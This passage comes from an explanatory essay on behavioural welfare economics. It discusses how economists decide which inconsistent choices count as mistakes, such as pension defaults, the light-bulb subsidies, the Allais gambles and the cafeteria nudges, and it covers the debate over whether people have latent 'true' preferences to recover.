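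The researchers then gave some people a lesson on compound interest. It greatly improved their knowledge, they reported using what they had learned, and their offers for complicated assets moved in the direction that would correct the usual underestimate. Yet they were no better off overall. Their offers changed only because of the motivational rhetoric that came with the teaching, and this rhetoric changed offers whether or not they needed correcting. Anyone who looked only at test scores or the direction in which offers moved would have judged the lesson a success.

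Pruning also lets P* assess a nudge, which it cannot do while every choice counts. Bernheim imagines a man, Norman, who knows nothing about finance and saves nothing. Advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would get him to save 10% of his income without teaching him anything. After a session with an adviser who explains the consequences but recommends nothing, he would save 8%, and if he then had to choose between saving nothing and saving 10%, he would save 10%. Only the decisions he makes after the session are well informed, so only they count, and judged by them, the advertisements make him better off.

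### Asking people whether they made a mistake

Savage discussed the Allais gambles in 1954, reversed his own first choice and said he had corrected an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people feel the same way. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw six rules for consistent choice drawn as diagrams with coloured circles. The rules included transitivity and branch independence, the rule about shared tickets that the popular Allais choices break.

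For each rule, subjects could either have a decision made by applying the rule or make it themselves, with real money at stake. About 85% chose the rule. To check that subjects weren't accepting any rule they were offered, the researchers also offered the reverse of each rule, such as "A over B and B over C, so C over A". Only about 10% accepted those.

Subjects then answered 33 questions about lotteries, picked to make them likely to break the rules. People who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, each subject saw the rule beside the choices that broke it, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In 47% of cases they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule. In 13% they dropped the rule, and in 37% they left the contradiction as it was.

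The 47% is decent evidence that people can regard such choices as mistakes by their own standards, and it would justify an economist in relying on the revised choices. It doesn't mean that about half of all inconsistencies are mistakes, given how the researchers selected the questions. These cases also don't fit Bernheim's test well, because the subjects could read the odds and the prizes on the screen but missed how one of their choices bore on another. Seeing the contradiction may itself push people towards consistency, although they could have been just as consistent by dropping the rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) criticises the main experiments of this kind for all involving some "education" or "preaching".

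Checking what people understand misses a lot, so a broader test would be useful. Bernheim and colleagues compared several methods in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, participants chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30. The sure sum was a dollar more than the gamble's average payout in half of the choices and a dollar less in the other half, so someone who cared only about averages would have taken it half the time. Participants took it 74% of the time. Before many of these choices, they also filled in a table of the odds and prizes, and got 11% of the tables wrong. Those who filled in the table correctly were, if anything, more cautious, taking the sure sum 75% of the time compared with 67% for those who didn't, so misreading the gamble doesn't explain the caution.

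But the same check missed a substantial share of plain errors in a second set of tasks, in which every ticket paid the same amount and people only had to pick the larger of two sums. The researchers also tried asking people how confident they were in each choice. Low confidence was a poor sign of a mistake, since people often reported it because the gamble might not pay off or because they liked both options about equally. Finally, the researchers tested whether people showed the same caution when there was no risk, which would suggest that the caution came from muddled thinking. Much of the similarity between choices with and without risk came from people who hadn't noticed that the risk was gone, and it shrank sharply among those who had.

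So the check on understanding probably misses many mistakes, and neither alternative is reliable enough to catch them. Missing a mistake is arguably less serious than seeing one where there is none, because it leaves the economist with a vaguer ranking or leads them to follow a bad choice, rather than to overrule a person who knew what she was doing.

### How pruning changes the best pension default

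Suppose a better contribution rate would be worth $300 to an employee, but she dislikes the paperwork for switching as much as losing $200. She is present-biased and counts everything in the future at half its value. When the time comes to fill in the form, she values the $300 benefit at only $150, so she stays on the default. A week earlier she would have committed herself to switching, because the paperwork and the benefit were then both in the future. Staying on the default costs her $100 if only the earlier decision counts, but leaves her better off if only the later one does. If both count, P* does not rank the two options.

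Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, fitted models of this kind to data on American workplace pensions. They found that the choice of frame makes little difference if employees stick with the default because they procrastinate or aren't paying attention. The best default then tends to be the highest contribution that the employer will match. Where the match is generous, a default of zero can cost workers 2% or more of their earnings.

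The data seemed to favour a different explanation, anchoring, in which the default shifts an employee's idea of how much she ought to save. Under anchoring, the welfare results depend heavily on which choices are pruned. If choices under every default count, the range of possible welfare effects is too wide to give much guidance. If only choices in a neutral frame count, where nothing serves as an anchor, workers' welfare hardly varies with the default. Higher defaults still cost employers and the government money, so the best default for society is zero. This result is awkward for supporters of automatic enrolment, and it depends on excluding every choice that an anchor has influenced. The researchers offer this exclusion as one possible restriction, and say that justifying it would require further evidence about how employees think.

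### When neither choice rests on a false belief

In *Which choices merit deference?*, Ferreira adapts the snack experiment into a story about Norah, who picks an apple a week ahead but a Snickers on the day. An economist could check whether she had misjudged how hungry she would be. But suppose she predicted her hunger exactly, and knows what both snacks taste like and what they will do to her diet. Then neither choice is a mistake by Bernheim's test, so both count, and P* doesn't rank the snacks. Similarly, the student isn't wrong about the mug whether she owns it or not, so the gap between $3.12 and $7.12 remains.

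The arguments for favouring one of Norah's choices don't depend on facts she has missed. Choosing ahead keeps her away from temptation, but people may appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and overthink it from a distance. Bernheim points out that supposedly nobody wishes on their deathbed that they had spent more time at the office. He wonders whether economists who always favour the long view are just successful workaholics who want everyone else to be like them.

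Bernheim and Rangel argue that Norah can't settle the matter by choosing which of her choices should count. She would have to decide this before the snack arrives, and a decision made in advance isn't a neutral test of whether decisions made in advance are better. The economist would also need a reason to trust that decision over the others, and if the reason were another choice, that choice would need justifying too, and so on without end.

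Ferreira proposes asking Norah afterwards, when the economist is assessing her welfare, which choices she would want herself to repeat. Only those choices count, and Ferreira calls them confirmed choices. If Norah says that she would want the Snickers in both situations, the Snickers is better for her. Economists who count only deliberate choices would usually favour the apple, reasoning that food within reach makes people impulsive. People seem to distinguish what they would do from what they would want themselves to do. In a survey of 929 people by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, which Ferreira cites, the two answers differed 28% of the time.

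Relying on confirmed choices has advantages. Someone who gave up pork out of concern for animals can disown her earlier orders of pork chops, which would otherwise always conflict with her new choices. A student who is happy to have watched television instead of revising can stand by that choice, and economists cannot then treat it as a mistake.

However, Norah's answer may depend on when the economist asks. If she wants the apple when asked after lunch and the Snickers when asked at four o'clock, the original problem returns. Ferreira defends using Norah's view at the time of the assessment because that is when somebody has to decide on her behalf, and suggests giving her good information and time to reflect. This works best when the decision takes effect at once. Most policies last much longer, and Ferreira accepts that what Norah wants today may be a poor guide to what she will want next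 week.

Asking people which of their choices they confirm also can't produce a ranking when they confirm none of them. If a smoker has smoked at every opportunity and now wishes she wouldn't, she disowns all of her choices to smoke, but she has never chosen not to smoke. Ferreira would leave open whether smoking is better for her, keep cigarettes legal, and offer free consultations with specialist doctors to smokers who want to quit.

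## How do economists try to recover true preferences?

Excluding mistaken choices helps only if some better ones remain. If a smoker considers every cigarette she has smoked a mistake but has never turned one down, none of her choices shows what she would prefer without error. Preference purification can still be used in such cases, because it estimates what a person would have chosen without her errors, even if she has never chosen that way. The economist assumes that she has a consistent latent preference and that some error makes her choices depart from it. He models the error, estimates both the preference and the error from her behaviour, and then removes the error. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, reports that researchers increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to decide unwisely.

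### The cafeteria

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler did much to popularise the idea. In 2003 they described a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. The director has to put something at the front. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler argued that the second aim makes no sense, because what customers choose depends on the arrangement. They concluded that since she can't avoid influencing customers, she should do it for their good, while leaving every dish on sale. They called this policy libertarian paternalism.

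In their book *Nudge*, Sunstein and Thaler aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so the cafeteria director isn't meant to impose her own views about diet. As Infante and colleagues reconstruct the argument, she should go by the choice a customer would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. She can't use customers' actual choices as the standard because those change with the layout of the food. The director therefore has to work out what the ideal choice would be. It must be the same for every layout, or she still has no consistent preference to guide her.

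Sunstein (2020), in a paper also called *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, has since put the standard more cautiously. He compares helpful interventions to a GPS device, which finds the route but lets the driver pick the destination. He would presume that people are the best judges of their own well-being if they are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. To find out what they would then choose, he suggests looking at their active, informed decisions rather than at defaults they never changed. But he goes further than "as judged by themselves" by allowing evidence about how people's lives go to rebut the presumption. If someone's choices may lead them to die early in exchange for very little, he doesn't think a regulator must always accept that as the person's own business.

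### Subtracting the error

To see how the subtraction works, suppose Norma would pay up to $3 more for a salad than for a sandwich when salads are at the front, and up to $1 more for a sandwich than for a salad when sandwiches are at the front. As before, P* does not rank the two at equal prices.

An economist might assume that being at the front adds the same amount, *k*, to the appeal of any dish. Let *a* be how much more a salad is really worth to her than a sandwich. Then her two answers give

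*a* + *k* = 3 and *k* − *a* = 1,

so *k* is 2 and *a* is 1. The front position is worth $2, and without its influence she would pay $1 more for the salad.

The result depends on the assumption that being at the front helps both dishes equally. Perhaps it helps only the salads, because people notice the sandwiches wherever they are placed. In that case, her answer with the sandwiches at the front contains no error, and the sandwich is really worth $1 more to her. Being at the front then adds $4 to the appeal of a salad, which fits her other answer. The two models fit her choices equally well but give opposite rankings of which lunch is better for her.

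Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein generalised this kind of reasoning in 2008. Like Bernheim and Rangel, they describe a choice by its options and its frame, but they also assume that the frame triggers a rule of thumb, which affects how a person's underlying preferences translate into her choice. If Norma only considers the first five dishes on the counter, her choice of pasta shows that she prefers it to the other four, but shows nothing about the pie in sixth place. An economist who knows her rule can tell which of her choices are informative. A planner who also knows her preferences can choose a frame in which the rule leads her to her favourite dish, here by moving it into the first five.

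### False beliefs and distorted odds

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin look for errors in beliefs. Suppose a fair coin has come up heads four times in a row, and a man would rather have $10 if the next toss is tails than $11 if it is heads. If he likes more money and better odds, he must mistakenly think that tails is more likely. The economist then infers that he would have chosen the $11 bet if he had known the odds.

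This is one of the safer forms of purification, since hardly anyone doubts that people prefer more money to less, and the true odds provide a standard outside the person's own mind. It does assume that he doesn't like tails for its own sake. Because it relies on the true odds, its scope is also narrow. The student who wants $7.12 for her mug isn't wrong about any odds, so correcting her beliefs wouldn't change her valuation.

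Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker go further and correct people's responses to known odds. They imagine a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical gambles with her health, but her answers don't fit expected utility theory, which the three researchers take to be the right standard for decisions under risk. They attribute the mismatch to a fault in how the survey measures preferences. Ideally someone would ask the patient to reconsider her answers, but nobody can, so they propose correcting them by calculation.

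To correct the patient's answers, the physician first fits prospect theory to them. This is a psychological account of how people actually choose under risk, in which they may treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are and give losses more weight than equal gains. He then keeps the resulting estimates of how much she values different states of health, but replaces her responses to probabilities and losses with those that expected utility theory requires.

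Suppose a patient said that living with her condition would be exactly as good as an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, expected utility theory puts the value of her condition at 0.8. But if her other answers show that she treats an 80% chance as if it were 60%, her condition is really worth only 0.6 to her. The operation on offer has a 70% chance of success, so the physician should operate if he uses the corrected value but not if he uses the uncorrected one.

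If she woke up, she would refuse, since she wanted at least an 80% chance. The physician would be overruling the answer she would give by appealing to her values. That may be right if she misjudges how large an 80% chance is. But she may understand the odds and hate the risk of dying during the operation, much as the people who choose Gamble 1 in Allais's puzzle may have good reason to want a certain half-million.

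Resetting the weight on losses raises the same doubt. If the student asks $7.12 for her mug only because she weighs losses more heavily than gains, removing that extra weight lowers her valuation to the choosers' $3.12, which implies that she would be better off with $5 than with the mug. This settles a comparison that P* leaves open, but only by treating her dislike of giving things up as an error.

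### Learning from people who ignore the default

These corrections require an economist to know how the error works. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, try to recover preferences with much less knowledge of the error. Their method compares groups of people who choose between the same two options under different frames, so each person needs to choose only once.

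Suppose a firm offers its staff a pension. When employees have to opt in, 40% enrol. When the firm enrols them automatically and they have to opt out, 90% stay in. If the default only ever pulls people towards itself, the staff divide into three groups:

| | If they must opt in | If they must opt out | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enrol | In | In | 40% |
| Never enrol | Out | Out | 10% |
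| Follow the default | Out | In | 50% |

The 40% who opt in have gone against the default, so they would also be in the plan if enrolment were automatic. The 10% who opt out would likewise stay out under the other rule. The remaining 50% must be following the default. Half of the staff therefore choose consistently, and the share of those people who favour enrolling is

40 / (40 + 10) = 80%.

Goldin and Reck need four assumptions to reach this figure. The default must not change which option is better for an employee. The employees who face one default must be comparable to those who face the other, as they would be if the firm assigned the defaults at random. Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults must prefer it. And nobody may be contrary, enrolling only when the firm doesn't do it for them. Dropping the last assumption weakens the main result surprisingly little, because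 the share of consistent choosers in favour is at least 80% even if some employees are contrary.

The third assumption is the most worrying. An employee might stay out of the plan under either default because she can't bear to have less to spend today. Her choices would be consistent, but both would be mistaken by the long-run standard. Sunstein also makes this objection and adds unrealistic optimism as another possible cause.

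Even if all four assumptions hold, the figures do not show what the default-followers want. Support for the plan could be anywhere from the original 40% of staff, if none of the followers would really prefer to enrol, to 90%, if all of them would. A single estimate requires a further assumption about how following the default relates to preference. If the followers' preferences are split in the same proportions as the consistent choosers', overall support is 80%. But they might follow the default because they have little at stake, or because they are younger and busier, and their preferences could then be quite different. A majority of staff would still favour enrolment as long as more than a fifth of the followers did.

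Economists can learn about the followers by making the decision easier and seeing what some of them do. Suppose the firm introduces a much simpler form, after which 50% opt in under one rule and 30% opt out under the other. The share who follow the default falls from 50% to 20%. The 30% who stop following it are made up of 10% of staff who favour the plan and 20% who oppose it. These former followers are far less keen on the plan than the people who always chose consistently, and support among the whole staff must now lie between 50% and 70%. The calculation is valid only if the simpler form doesn't change what anybody wants.

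Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American health care and insurance firm that switched to automatic enrolment in April 1998. The share of new employees in the plan was 49.1% before the switch and 85.9% after it. These figures imply that about 63% chose consistently, and that 77.7% of those favoured enrolling. Groups of employees who were more consistent also tended to be keener on the plan, which suggests that those who followed the default were less keen. Assuming that followers had the same preferences as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71% of followers would prefer to enrol. When they assumed instead that people followed the default because they had little to gain by switching, the estimate fell to 56%. Estimated support among all employees was 75% under the first assumption and 69% under the second, so both models found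 a clear majority in favour of the plan despite their different estimates for followers.

### The light-bulb experiment

Another approach is to remove the error in practice and watch what people do. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this for light bulbs. Many countries had restricted incandescent bulbs, partly on the grounds that shoppers overlook their running costs. The main alternative at the time, the compact fluorescent bulb, used a quarter of the electricity and lasted about eight times as long. But it contained mercury and took longer to warm up, so shoppers might have had good reasons to avoid it.

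In an online experiment with 1,533 Americans, participants had $10 to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at 15 pairs of prices. Some then learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, counting bulbs and electricity, and had to answer a question about the difference. The control group instead read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings. Everyone then made the 15 choices again, and the researchers carried out one of each person's decisions.

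About 77% of the informed group chose the fluorescent bulb when prices were equal, roughly 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb, relative to the incandescents, by $2.30 on average. The effect was similar when participants also read about the bulb's mercury and slow warm-up, which makes it less likely that they were only trying to please the researchers.

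To turn these results into a measure of welfare, Allcott and Taubinsky assume that the information removed ignorance and inattention and did nothing else. A person's second set of choices then shows her true preferences, and the change from the first set shows the size of her error. A subsidy makes a buyer better off if she had been undervaluing the fluorescent bulb by more than she thinks she loses by switching to it. For each extra dollar of subsidy, the researchers could compare the two amounts:

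| Buyers who switch | Share of packages | What they think they lose | How much they undervalue the bulb | Net effect per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a subsidy of $1 | 12.6% | $0.50 | $2.11 | +$1.61 |
| When it rises to $2 | 5.2% | $1.50 | $2.16 | +$0.66 |
| When it rises to $3 | 2.8% | $2.50 | $3.41 | +$0.91 |
| When it rises to $4 | 3.0% | $3.50 | $1.77 | −$1.73 |
| Only under a ban | 4.3% | $15 | $1.77 | −$13.23 |

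The best subsidy is therefore about $3. A ban makes people worse off by an average of 44 cents per package because of the small group in the last row, who would rather pay $10 for incandescents than take a fluorescent bulb free. The $15 is an assumption, since these buyers' preference was beyond the top of the scale, but the ban still did harm when the researchers tried $12, $20 or the buyers' own estimates.

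Measuring each person twice showed that, among people close to switching bulbs at equal prices, the information raised the value they placed on the fluorescent bulb by $2.11. But it increased sales only as much as a 94-cent price cut would have. An economist who compared total sales with and without the information, as Chetty and colleagues did with price tags, would have estimated the error at less than half its actual size.

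Allcott and Taubinsky describe the assumption that the information only corrected errors as perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. It is open to doubt because only about 30% of the informed group gave a correct figure for the savings when asked afterwards. If the others were still undervaluing the bulb, the true error is larger than the measured one. Scaling up the measured error to match the people who got the figure right reduces the harm from a ban to 22 cents. In a further scenario, many people who seemed nearly indifferent between the bulbs had an additional bias that information can't correct. The best subsidy then rises to $8, and a ban makes people better off by $1.22 per package.

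The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,087 shoppers in four home improvement stores. Explaining running costs to shoppers had no detectable effect on which bulbs they bought, although a discount of about 20% raised the fluorescent share by some 10 percentage points. Shoppers may already have known the costs from the stores' displays, which would leave little error for a ban to correct. Or they may have been too distracted to use what they had just heard, in which case the information failed to remove the error.

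### Does an economist need a model?

Supporters of P* would rather avoid such assumptions. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue instead that a policymaker who faces inconsistent choices should use a model of how people make them. The case for a model is strongest where people overlook things. Suppose a shopper would like the muesli on the top shelf best but never looks up, so she always buys the cornflakes at eye level. She never takes muesli when cornflakes are available, so P* ranks the cornflakes higher. Recording more of her purchases would not correct the ranking, because none of them conflict.

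In 2012, Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay modelled a shopper who picks her favourite among the options she notices. They assumed that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. Suppose she buys cornflakes when the shop has cornflakes, muesli and porridge, but switches to porridge when the muesli sells out. If she hadn't noticed the muesli, its absence would have changed nothing, so she must have noticed it and preferred the cornflakes. If she had kept buying cornflakes, an economist using the model could not tell whether she had noticed the muesli, and so would not rank it against the cornflakes.

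The inference relies on the model being right. Another shopper might choose by price, taking the middle-priced of three cereals and the cheaper of two. If muesli is the most expensive and porridge the cheapest, she will make the same purchases as the first shopper, but they won't show whether she prefers cornflakes to muesli.

Bernheim's main objection to purification is that economists can easily invent several explanations of the same choices, and these can have different implications for welfare. He gives five readings of the standard model of present bias, all of which predict the same behaviour. In one, the person's true preferences are patient and an irrational pull towards the present distorts them. In another, her true preferences are impatient, and an irrational anxiety about the distant future makes her give it too much weight. The other three involve a bargain between a planner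 and a pleasure-seeker inside her, a separate self for each decision she might face, and a dislike of being tempted.

The disagreement between the first two is large. Suppose the person with a present-bias factor of 0.5 and a long-run discount factor of 1 can have 10 units of utility now or 30 two periods from now. If the extra weight she puts on the present is the error, the later reward is worth the full 30 to her and she should wait. If anxiety about the future is the error, her true preferences halve the value of a reward for each period of delay, so the 30 is worth only 7.5 and she should take the 10.

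Testing the model against more choices can't settle this, since any choice that fits one reading fits the other. Evidence from outside the choices may not settle it either. In an earlier model by Manzini and Mariotti, a person first rules out whole categories of options for psychological reasons, then picks what she prefers from the rest. If Norma rules out everything fried and then takes the tastiest dish left, an economist could treat her rule either as an error that keeps her from the chips or as the part of her decision that reflects what she cares about. Bernheim grants that brain research might show that two separate systems are at work, but doubts that it could show which of them should be called preference. Some economists make that judgement openly. Rees-Jones's list of forces that lead people astray includes preferences that the researcher considers irrelevant to welfare.

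I don't think this objection rescues P* from the case of the muesli, though.

To correct the ranking under Bernheim's own framework, an economist must show that the shopper overlooked the muesli and exclude her purchases for that reason. This requires evidence about her attention that purchases alone don't provide. If she made no other choice between the two cereals, P* can't rank them once those purchases are excluded, though a model could still estimate which she prefers.

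An economist who excludes a choice has to show that something went wrong, while one who purifies it also has to know how far the error moved the choice and in which direction. Bernheim accepts that economists know this in some settings, and in 2016 he treated purification as a special case of his own approach. He objects that purification works only if the preferences left at the end are consistent, which pushes economists into claiming to understand decisions better than they do. The light-bulb experiment relies less on such claims than most. Allcott and Taubinsky note that their method amounts to dropping the uninformed choices from the welfare-relevant domain, so a supporter of P* could accept it too.

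Goldin and Reck take a position between the two. They object that P* is hard to apply when each person faces only one frame, and that it gives no guidance about people swayed by the frame, who are the ones a change of default affects. They also object that full models often give different answers when the data can't distinguish between them. Their own assumptions hold under many models, including one in which passive employees consider only the default. An economist can therefore report the range those assumptions allow and show how much each further assumption narrows it.

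## Do people have true preferences to recover?

In their estimates for employees who follow the pension default, Goldin and Reck assume that each employee has a preference about enrolling, even though their choice doesn't reveal it. Some may have no such preference for an economist to recover. They may care about both retirement and this month's rent, never have settled how much each matters, and go along with whichever option needs no paperwork.

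Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden believe that this is a problem for preference purification in general. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), a reply to one of their critics, they conclude that there is no general reason to expect people to have latent preferences that stay the same from one context to another.

### The rational agent inside the person

Their argument begins with four assumptions that they attribute to supporters of purification:

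1. People's choices depend on things that seem to have no bearing on their interests, such as where a dish is on the counter.
2. The better option for a person is the one she would choose if she made no errors.
3. These latent preferences are her own judgements. They don't simply follow some fact outside her mind, such as how rich or healthy an option would make her.
4. Her latent preferences don't depend on the context.

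It is hard to explain why a person's own judgements would be so consistent. Consistency would be unsurprising if they followed an objective ranking, which is why Infante and colleagues accept that paying more for identical energy is a mistake. Without such a ranking, the consistency has to come from the person. She must have some way of reasoning that would give the same answer in every context if nothing interfered with it. According to Infante and colleagues, supporters of purification never describe this reasoning and only list the faults it is free of.

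If a supporter of this approach stopped assuming that latent preferences are the person's own judgements and adopted an objective standard of welfare, there would be little point in talking about that person's preferences. Sunstein and Thaler would then also be unable to claim that they make people better off "as judged by themselves".

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The shell gives the agent poor information and carries out its decisions badly, and the economist tries to see through it to the agent inside. Infante and colleagues suggest only that the method makes sense if people are like this, not that anyone literally believes they are.

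They find no support for such an agent in psychology. A prominent position draws attention to a dish, and people give more weight to whatever has their attention. This explains equally well why a customer takes cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is. Calling one of these choices correct adds nothing to the explanation. Some economists might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2, but System 2 may not be able to rank everything by itself. It evolved later than the fast, automatic System 1, and its main role seems to be to help when System 1 runs into difficulty.

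### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Even if no actual mind works like this, perhaps perfect reasoning would lead to consistent preferences. Sunstein and Thaler joke that standard economics assumes people with the intellect of Einstein, the memory of an IBM computer and the willpower of Gandhi. Infante and colleagues imagine a man, SuperReasoner, who has all three and also knows everything in every publication and database. In other respects he is like Joe, an ordinary customer who takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently, and would pay a little extra to have that one. Would SuperReasoner's choice also depend on the display?

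He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to decide how much each of these matters, and nobody has identified a calculation that would settle it. Suppose his reasoning leaves the question open. He doesn't believe that the cake is better for him when it is at the front, but he shares Joe's feelings, so he is drawn to it there. He has to take something, so he follows his inclination. Infante and colleagues can't find any principle of sound reasoning that he breaks. If they are right, a person who makes no errors can still choose inconsistently, so Joe's inconsistency doesn't prove that Joe made an error.

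A person can avoid being exploited by a dealer with a money pump without being able to rank all of her options, so the risk of exploitation doesn't show that rationality requires a complete ranking. For example, nobody can pump money out of a person who never exchanges anything, yet what she ends up with depends on what she started with, which no fixed ranking of goods explains. Even if rationality did require a complete ranking, SuperReasoner could comply by tossing a coin and always sticking to the result, from which the cafeteria director would learn nothing about Joe.

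Savage corrected his answers to the Allais gambles by asking himself whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. There was nothing wrong with this, but he was letting a third inclination overrule one of the first two. Someone who felt surer about Gamble 4 could have switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 instead.

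Infante and colleagues also question the physician's calculation for his unconscious patient, which treats her as if she thought an 80% chance was a 60% chance. Her answers fit that false belief, but she probably didn't hold it, because the survey gave her the odds and she would presumably have said 80% if asked. The physician still needs a figure, and Infante and colleagues have no objection if he adjusts her answers to fit a convenient model, as long as he doesn't claim to have found what she really preferred. They call this adjustment regularisation, and compare it to assigning a single address to somebody with two homes in a study of unemployment.

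The SuperReasoner case assumes that his reasons don't settle the choice between cake and fruit. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that reasons never settle such choices. It does shift the burden of proof, so an economist who says that Joe has a latent preference for fruit needs evidence for it beyond his inconsistent choices.

### What Joe regrets

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, tries to provide such evidence. He agrees that there is no rational agent inside us, but denies that purification needs one. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to show that health matters more to Joe than sweets do, and that he would prefer fruit if he weren't making a mistake. On this view, we don't need a theory of how Joe's mind would arrive at that preference.

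Infante and colleagues reply by adding details to Joe's story. He also says, just as consistently, that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict with themselves. He regrets the cake when he isn't hungry and is looking at his waistline in the mirror, but if he had arrived at the cafeteria with only enough money for fruit, he would have regretted not being able to buy cake. Asking him which situation reveals his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on where he is when someone asks. Ferreira's proposal to let Norah confirm her own choices had the same problem.

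Hausman also suggests observing people's preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify such a setting, because two procedures that both seem unbiased can produce opposite rankings. For some pairs of options, people tend to choose one when they can have either, but put a higher price on the other when they value each separately. This effect is called preference reversal.

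Hausman's argument is stronger if Joe rejects the cake wherever he is, even while he is eating it. That would be a failure of self-control, and it seems reasonable to say that Joe really prefers the fruit. Some people are surely like this, but an economist would need more than a few expressions of regret to find out whether Joe is one of them.

### Tidying up a person's attitudes

Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which depends only on how well a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, and not on how she acquired them. Infante and colleagues instead look for a process of reasoning that would produce consistent preferences. For Beck, a person's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes fitted together but were otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. Beck compares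 this to tidying a room. We can describe how the room would look if it were tidy without supposing that a tidy room already exists inside it.

Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires her to choose fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is hers, but intends to have the cake. Her attitudes would be consistent if she intended to have the fruit instead, or if she stopped intending to stay healthy. Each solution changes one intention, so neither is obviously closer to her actual attitudes.

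Beck breaks the tie by appealing to the common belief that health is generally good for people. Beck can do this by adopting a view that Hausman developed with Michael McPherson, that a person's preferences are only evidence of what makes her life go well, and satisfying them is not itself what makes it go well. Preferences are good evidence when they concern her own welfare, rest on the relevant facts and are free of rational flaws. Other evidence can then decide between two equally consistent sets of preferences.

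This answers the complaint that purification has no basis in psychology, because Beck makes no claim about how anyone's mind works. Beck accepts that economists then need some views of their own about what is good for people, which many supporters of purification had hoped to avoid. Common beliefs about welfare also don't always resolve an inconsistency. For example, they don't determine whether the student with the mug should lower her $7.12 or raise her $3.12. Heutel (2024), in *Behavioral economics and the evidential defense of welfare economics*, argues that treating preferences as evidence doesn't justify purifying them.

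### When several trade-offs are reasonable

Thoma (2021) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that supporters of purification face a dilemma. If latent preferences are actual mental states, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgement. This may be true of a smoker who is trying to quit, but it hardly describes people who pick Gambles 1 and 4. If latent preferences are instead what a person would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what she wants now. For example, she might have no wish to read if she already knew everything, but reading could still benefit her today.

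Thoma avoids this problem by starting from people's desires about the features of their options, such as the taste, price and healthiness of a snack. When a person chooses, she combines these desires into an overall judgement, often on the spot. She can get this wrong by her own standards, for example if she doesn't realise that mince pies are sweet. But there may be no single right way to combine her desires. One snack might be healthy and tasty but expensive, another tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third cheap and healthy but bland. Someone who wants all three qualities may not want any of them to a precise degree. Purification would then fail even if the economist knew everything about her desires.

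It might seem that this can't be a problem if rationality requires people to have consistent preferences. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that it still is. One of the examples is about somebody choosing a flat:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | Medium | Close |
| B | Medium | Short | Far |
| C | Large | Long | Medium |

Suppose a woman is choosing between three flats. She prefers B to A because it is larger and has a shorter commute. She prefers C to B because it is larger still and closer to nature. But she prefers A to C because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Each time, two advantages outweigh one drawback, and her preferences form a circle. Even if she ought to break the circle, she could do so by reversing any one of the three preferences, and perhaps neither the rules of consistency nor her desires determine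 which. Until she decides, there may be no fact about which flat is best for her. An economist who picks one for her is making the decision on her behalf rather than correcting a mistake.

Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives this argument. If a customer chooses one snack in some contexts and a different one in others, and there is no clear evidence of a mistake, each choice may reflect a reasonable balance between her desires. P* therefore leaves the two snacks unranked. If she never chooses liquorice when anything else is available, the other snacks appear better for her no matter how she balances her desires.

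This defends the gaps in P* better than Bernheim's remark that they reflect the limits of our knowledge, because some gaps may exist where there is nothing more to know. The defence is less convincing where P* does rank options, since the person may have chosen in only a few contexts or may never have noticed one of the options, like the shopper who overlooks the muesli.

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, which defends his 2018 book, Sugden replies that a person's sense of what matters may depend on the moment as much as her choice of snack does. He cites Kahneman's finding that people overrate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. If so, desires are no more stable a foundation than preferences. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to calculate the best snack from a fixed list of desires. It matters less for P*, because an option she chooses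 no matter what is on her mind does well by all of her shifting standards.

### Does correcting a mistake need an inner agent?

Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) accepts much of the case against other versions of behavioural welfare economics but argues that it doesn't apply to his own. He counts a choice as a mistake only if it rests on an error of fact or logic, and he doesn't require the remaining choices to be consistent.

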